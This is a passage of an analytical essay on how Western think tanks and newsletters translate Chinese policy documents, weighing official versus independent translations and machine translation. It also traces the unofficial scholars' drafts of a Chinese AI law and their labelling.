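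Most technical terms are easier to translate than *anquan*, and CSET has a shared reference for them. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* is a spreadsheet that lists each Chinese term with its pronunciation, an English translation, notes and the date of the last change. Anyone can download it and reuse it for non-commercial purposes. The entries include terms for weapons, universities, drugs, government programmes and AI models, and Murphy was still revising them in March 2026.

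In the notes, Murphy marks some translations as tentative and explains that "360 Smart Brain", the English name given for a Chinese AI model, comes from English-language press reports because the company's website has no English. The entry for a housing and health project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has only the note "CAS thing". The glossary keeps the English name of a company or programme consistent across translations, but it can't do this for a word like *anquan*, whose best translation depends on the sentence.

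### What official English versions leave out

The Chinese government publishes its own English versions of many important texts, often quickly. Xinhua, the state news agency, published *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) on 28 October 2025, the same day it published the Chinese text. CSET's version is dated 13 February 2026. CSET says it retranslated the text because, in Murphy's opinion, Xinhua's version "glosses over much of the nuance of the Chinese version".

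There is good evidence that this happens in foreign policy. In *What is Lost in Translation?* (2022), Sabine Mokry, then a doctoral student at Leiden University, compared passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with their official English translations. She looked at how the documents described the world and China's goals and methods, and sorted the differences into minor ones, differences in degree, and substantive ones that changed the meaning.

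More than half of the documents contained at least one difference, and almost half contained one that was more than minor. Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?*, a summary of the study, reports that 91% of the substantive differences and 68% of the differences in degree altered the intentions China seemed to be signalling. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese text showed more ambition to depart from existing international rules. For instance, the Chinese text of the report to the 2017 Party Congress said that China would speed up the transformation of global governance, while the official English said that China had encouraged its "evolution".

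Some differences were omissions. The official English version of Xi's remarks at the 2016 G20 summit left out his detailed description of the problems of the international environment. Mokry's example of a substantive difference is less convincing. The Chinese version of a 2019 policy paper places the United Nations at the core of the "current" system of global governance, and the English drops "current". That could be a sign that China wants a different system later, or a translator may have thought the word unnecessary.

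The Chinese and English versions of every report to a Party Congress differed, but those of most policy papers and leaders' domestic speeches did not. MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate* adds that, according to Mokry, the core policy objectives remained intact in the English. Official translations are therefore a reasonable guide to China's policy, but a poor guide to how forcefully the government has stated it. Mokry did not study technology policy, but Murphy's complaint about Xinhua suggests that the same caution applies there.

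### A sentence about supply chains

Foreign translators can err in the other direction. Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* reports on a study that disputed a warlike reading of one of Xi's speeches. According to the study, he was talking about ideological tensions with the West, not armed conflict.

A speech Xi gave in April 2020 shows how much can depend on a single sentence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, publishes Chinese texts beside English translations in an online library. Its translation of the speech, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, makes Xi sound as if he plans to start a trade war. In it, he wants other countries' industries to depend more on China so that it can form "deterrent capabilities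 based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners".

The Chinese is 形成对外方人为断供的强有力反制和威慑能力. The word 对 can mean "to" or "against". In the CSIS text, it applies only to 外方 ("foreigners"), so that China cuts off supply *to* them. But countermeasures and deterrents are normally *against* something, here foreigners cutting off supply to China. This second reading matches the official English in the English edition of *Qiushi*, the Party journal that published the speech, where Xi (2021) wants a "deterrent against attempts by other countries to sever our supply chains".

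The CSIS text seems to have come from CSET. The opening paragraphs of CSET's translation match it word for word, including a misprint in which Xi has "presided over many meanings" instead of meetings. But CSET's introduction to Xi (2020) gives the defensive reading, that Xi wanted other countries to depend on Chinese technology to dissuade them from trade wars. Anyone who compared this introduction with the sentence in the CSIS library would have noticed a problem. CSIS prints the Chinese alongside the English, which makes such errors easier to find, and asks readers to report them.

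The official English translation is also unreliable in places. In the Chinese text, Xi speaks of tightening international production chains' dependence on China, but in *Qiushi*'s English version he speaks of deepening "China's involvement in global industrial chains". *Qiushi* also translates "assassin's mace" technologies as technologies that give China "a decisive advantage". A reader of the official version would learn that Xi wanted a deterrent, but not that he wanted it to rest on other countries' dependence on China.

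Even a perfect translation would not show how China will use that dependence. To deter other countries from cutting off its supplies, China must be able to cut off theirs, and it could use this power for other purposes. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Five Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* treats the speech as evidence of the leadership's thinking and calls the underlying strategy "the political economy of systemic confrontation". This judgement about policy is defensible, but it needs better support than the mistranslated sentence.

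### Machine translation

The article that Ding translated in 2024 was about whether AI would put translators out of work. Its author described an argument over whether growing up with two languages delays children's speech. Her opponent cited an English abstract that began "There was limited evidence to suggest" such a delay. In academic English, "limited evidence" usually means too little to support the conclusion, but her opponent took it to mean that some evidence existed. According to ChinAI, Google Translate and ChatGPT made the same mistake when translating the sentence into Chinese.

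This example shows how a fluent translation can mislead. But the software was translating into Chinese and is now more than two years old, so the example is weak evidence of how well current models translate Chinese into English.

Mokry had already found machine translation useful for checking official English. She ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL to see whether the results would reveal the differences she had found by hand. Both programs revealed every difference in degree. Google Translate revealed 94.7% of the substantive differences and DeepL 97.4%. The only substantive difference that both missed involved 大国, literally "big country", which Mokry translates as "great power". The official English had called China "a country" that suffered humiliation. 大国 is one of the words that CSET's translators explain in a footnote, because they translate it in two ways.

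By 2026, people were using AI for much bigger translation jobs. In August 2020, the China newsletter Sinocism (2020) shared a rough English version of a newspaper article of more than 6,000 characters, made with DeepL and quickly edited. Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is a bilingual edition of the complete plan, and it credits the translation and formatting to Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic.

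The English headings are readable, but the first slightly mistranslates 中国式现代化, one of Xi's catchphrases, as "Modernization with Chinese Characteristics". CSET translates it as "Chinese-style modernization" and keeps "with Chinese characteristics" for 中国特色, a much older phrase, as in "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Someone tracing how the Party's language has changed would want to keep the two apart. One heading is not a fair test of a whole translation, and users can easily prevent this mistake by giving the software a glossary. Readers can also check the English against the Chinese, which is included.

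When translation is cheap, the choice of text matters more. The Loop's *Lost in translation* argues that Western governments were late to notice China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, although Chinese sources had long signalled it. More English text would not have helped officials who did not know which documents to take seriously. Even an accurate translation can mislead readers if the translator mistakes a scholars' draft for a government bill.

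Explanatory notes are less of an advantage than they used to be. CSET's translation of the Party proposal explains slogans such as the "Two Establishes", which affirm Xi's position as leader and the guiding role of his ideas, but a current language model can explain them too. An editor like Murphy is harder to replace. He keeps terms consistent from year to year, tells readers why he distrusts the official version, and puts his name to the result.

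Human editors could also use more help from software. CSET's introduction to the Party proposal twice says that the Fifth Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee, approved it in October 2025, but the first line of the translation correctly names the Fourth Plenum. A language model asked to compare the introduction with the translation would probably have caught the mistake before publication.

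## How the projects share work: the drafts of a Chinese AI law

In 2023 China's State Council announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law. That August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published its own complete model law, and an English translation came out the same month. People from three of the four projects worked on the translation. Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI edited it, with contributions from Ben Murphy of CSET, DigiChina's co-founder Rogier Creemers, and Hunter Dorwart. DigiChina published it as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), a guest translation that it said it had not edited "for accuracy or house style".

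Sharing the work made the translation fast, but the English needed another proofread. Article 54 lets regulators order companies to "eliminate the eliminate hidden dangers". Article 63 sets the fine for working without a permit but cites Article 32, which is about answering the public's questions, instead of Article 24, which contains the permit rule. The wrong citation may come from the Chinese draft, and a footnote like those CSET adds would have made clear whether it did.

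### Permits, foundation models and human control

DigiChina published a forum on the draft, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), with an introduction by Webster and comments from five specialists, including Jason Zhou and Dorwart. Jason Zhou's comments focus on three parts of the draft.

The draft's main proposal is a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a government permit before developing or offering anything on the list. For everything else, it would only have to file information with the authorities within ten working days of launch. The regulator would normally decide on a permit within 45 days of accepting an application, and could fine a company that went ahead without one up to 4% of its previous year's revenue. Jason Zhou compared this to the European Union's AI Act, which also regulates systems according to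 risk, and pointed out that its effect depends on what goes on the list. The draft is vague about that. Article 23 requires the regulator to weigh AI's importance to the economy and society against the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or stole it, but does not mention systems that cause harm without an attacker.

Article 43 covers foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many uses. Their developers would have to manage security risks, stop serving customers who seriously broke the law, and avoid abusing a dominant market position. They would also have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a "social responsibility report" every year. Jason Zhou wrote that the outside body would produce this report, but in the English text it seems to be the developer's job.

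Articles 25 and 50 deal with human control, but only for AI on the negative list. To get a permit under Article 25, a company would need staff with expertise in human supervision, "safe and controllable" technical measures, and a chief who is a Chinese citizen. Article 50 would require providers to make sure people can intervene or take over at any time while a system is running automatically.

Jason Zhou saw these provisions as "further evidence of a degree of convergence" between Chinese and foreign experts on frontier AI risk. Article 50 supports this fairly well. Article 43 supports it less, because the risks it names are to national security, the public interest, people's rights and economic order, and part of it could have come from a competition law. DigiChina named Zhou's employer, Concordia AI, above the comments and linked to the full translation, so readers could allow for Concordia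 AI's interest and check the text themselves.

### What the projects called the drafts

DigiChina's note on the translation describes the model law as an "unofficial scholars' draft". In the forum, Webster used the history of China's privacy law to explain why this matters. A CASS team produced a draft in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort then stalled for years. When officials took it up again in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that very little of the 2005 draft survived into the law that took effect in 2021. Webster added that scholars' drafts have at other times fed directly into official ones.

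CSET's introduction to Zhang and colleagues' rival draft of March 2024 has no such warning. It calls the text a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law" that has "circulated among legal scholars", which suggests that scholars only read the draft, when in fact scholars wrote it.

Article 24 of the 2024 draft would often let developers train models on copyrighted data without permission or payment, as long as they marked the source. A journalist who trusted CSET's label could wrongly report that Beijing was planning to legalise this, when only the scholars had suggested it. The CASS team later proposed a different rule in version 3.0 of its model law, which, according to Concordia AI, would allow such training for open-source models unless the creators opted out.

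The label became more confusing when the translation was reused. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory copied the English text into its AGORA database. The draft by Zhang and colleagues has a clearer title there, "Scholars' Draft", but it is surrounded by standard wording that would suit a bill in a legislature, which credits the draft to "an authority not tracked by name" and links to an "official source". AGORA's copy also lacks CSET's footnotes, including the one that corrects "AGI" in Article 17. AGORA does include a warning that notes may be left out, and a link to the original translation, where readers can find them.

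### Later versions and other drafts

By October 2026, four groups of scholars had published at least six drafts between them.

| Draft | Drafters | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Model law 1.0, August 2023 | CASS team | Full translation at DigiChina |
| AI Law, March 2024 | Group linked to China University of Political Science and Law | Full translation by CSET |
| Model law 2.0, April 2024 | CASS team | Comparison with 1.0 in ChinAI |
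| Model law 3.0, March 2025 | CASS team | Summary by Concordia AI; drafters' own translation |
| AI Basic Law 1.0, April 2026 | Nanjing University | Summary by Concordia AI |
| AI Law 1.0, October 2026 | Zhejiang University | No full translation known |

ChinAI issue #262, Ding's *Expert Draft AI Law Changelog* (2024), carried Saad Siddiqui's account of how the CASS team had revised its draft from version 1.0 through 1.1 to 2.0, and linked to DigiChina's earlier coverage. The comparison suited a newsletter, since few readers would compare two drafts of more than 70 articles line by line. Concordia AI compared the CASS draft with the rival 2024 draft in a spring 2024 report.

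After that, it was mainly Concordia AI that followed the drafts. Its summary of version 3.0 highlighted new protections for whistleblowers, more ethics reviews in public bodies, and a requirement that the government review rules that hinder innovation or compromise safety. But Concordia AI judged that the new version had "not significantly" refined the drafting team's earlier ideas on safety, and reminded readers that it was "not an official government draft".

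The CASS team then published its own English version in June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 drafters and presents the text as a contribution to AI governance worldwide. Foreign readers no longer have to wait for a translator, but the team's description of its own work is partly promotional.

The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, less than half the length of either earlier proposal, and would leave most details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law alongside separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains this and reports that two articles in state media that April had argued against a unified law. One objection was that conditions were "not ripe".

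Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) describes the Zhejiang draft, which covers questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many approvals. Concordia AI's brief of 15 October 2026, listed in the archive of AI Safety in China, includes "expert draft AI Laws" among its subjects.

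### Where the law stands

China still had no unified national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council had promised in its 2026 legislative plan that comprehensive AI legislation "will be accelerated" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). In July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the AI Law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, another official at the agency, repeated the promise on 3 November.

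The National People's Congress (NPC), which would have to pass the law, has been less eager. In March its Standing Committee planned only to "conduct further research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) names several bills on the committee's agenda, including ones on childcare and cross-border corruption, but no AI law. On 6 November, three days after Wang spoke, the committee passed the corruption law. The committee's only AI business reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was ratifying an agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

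Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether China should hurry to pass a comprehensive AI law. In a late 2025 essay, Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS team, called for such a law, to be followed by a power for the State Council to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. AI Safety in China summarised the essay, including Zhou's admission that China's legal scholars had reached no consensus on the need for a comprehensive law. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS institute, gave a joint interview with Dai Xin of Peking University in July 2026. The excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) favour separate rules for each sector first, and a national law "once the necessary conditions are in place".

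More than two and a half years after CSET published its translation of "China's proposed AI Law", no official draft seems to be public. When one appears, it may draw heavily on the scholars' work or, like the privacy law, very little.

### The people and texts they share

Few people explain Chinese AI policy in English. Helen Toner of CSET translated an article about the AI scientist Zeng Yi for ChinAI in 2019. Ten days after the Politburo's April 2025 study session, DigiChina published a forum in which eight specialists, including Toner, said what was "new, old, and missing" in Xi's message. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, had also written in the 2023 forum on the model law.

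DigiChina was still holding such forums in 2026, though its home page had no news. For *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, it asked science and technology specialists to assess the leaders' May meeting.

Gabriel Wagner, who now writes much of Concordia AI's newsletter, compiled *China x AI Reference list* (2025) with Siddiqui and two others. They thank Jason Zhou and Ding for comments on earlier versions, and they correctly describe both the CASS draft and its 2024 rival as unofficial. But the four analyses of the drafts' contents that they recommend all come from DigiChina, ChinAI or Concordia AI. Siddiqui wrote one of them, and Jason Zhou contributed to another. These are sensible recommendations, and there may have been little else in English to recommend. Still, a newcomer who followed the list could easily assume that the analyses came from a whole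 field rather than from a few colleagues.

Other translators fill some of the gaps. DigiChina translated the April 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI. For the revised rules, Webster linked instead to China Law Translate, a website that publishes Chinese laws in English.

The staff of Interpret: China, the CSIS library, publish their criteria for choosing documents, which include the author's affiliations, how widely others cite the text, and whether it represents the "official line" or a new argument. A translator who applied these criteria to the 2024 draft would have had trouble calling it China's proposed law. The library has links to the same circle. Bill Bishop of Sinocism sits on its advisory board, and the library's mistranslation of Xi's sentence about supply chains apparently came from CSET.

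The Center for Strategic Translation, directed by the essayist Tanner Greer, adds introductions, glossaries and commentary to Party documents for readers with no special knowledge of China. It also set up seminars to teach young journalists, graduate students and government analysts to read such texts themselves. Training more readers seems the best long-term way to reduce the reliance on so few people.

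Some useful work comes from individuals. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on David Cowhig's personal blog, translates a Chinese professor's article from *Guangming Daily*. Cowhig begins by explaining that the newspaper is a Party paper aimed mainly at intellectuals, which gives readers a better idea of the text's standing than CSET gave them for the 2024 draft.

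### Does the overlap help?

Overlap between the projects is a useful check when each works from the Chinese text separately. DigiChina, Concordia AI and the reading list all treated the scholars' drafts as unofficial, so a reader who checked any of them would have noticed the problem with CSET's label. Concordia AI's reading of CAICT's safety tests, which differed from Ding's, was helpful for the same reason.

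The check is much weaker when several projects rely on one translation. Murphy, Creemers and Concordia AI's staff could correct each other while they worked on the model law, which probably improved the translation. But there was no separate English version of that draft to compare with the wording they agreed on, so the forum's readers would have had no easy way to find out if they had misunderstood an article. AGORA's copy of the 2024 draft also adds no evidence that CSET translated it correctly.

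People on different projects can share opinions as well as texts. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a 2023 article by Toner, Ding and Jenny Xiao, argued that Chinese models were further behind Western ones than many people thought. A reader who found this view in both ChinAI and Toner's work might have thought that Ding and Toner had reached it independently, although they had made the argument together.

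The circle may also have made an AI law look closer than it was. Translators had little to translate when the legislature did nothing, so readers heard much more about new drafts than about the lack of progress in the NPC. One of the better correctives came from outside the four projects. Changhao, who writes the NPC Observer newsletter, went through the 2025 year-end reports of the NPC's committees for news of bills that delegates had proposed. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists the AI law among the "closely watched" proposals on which the committees had provided no meaningful update.
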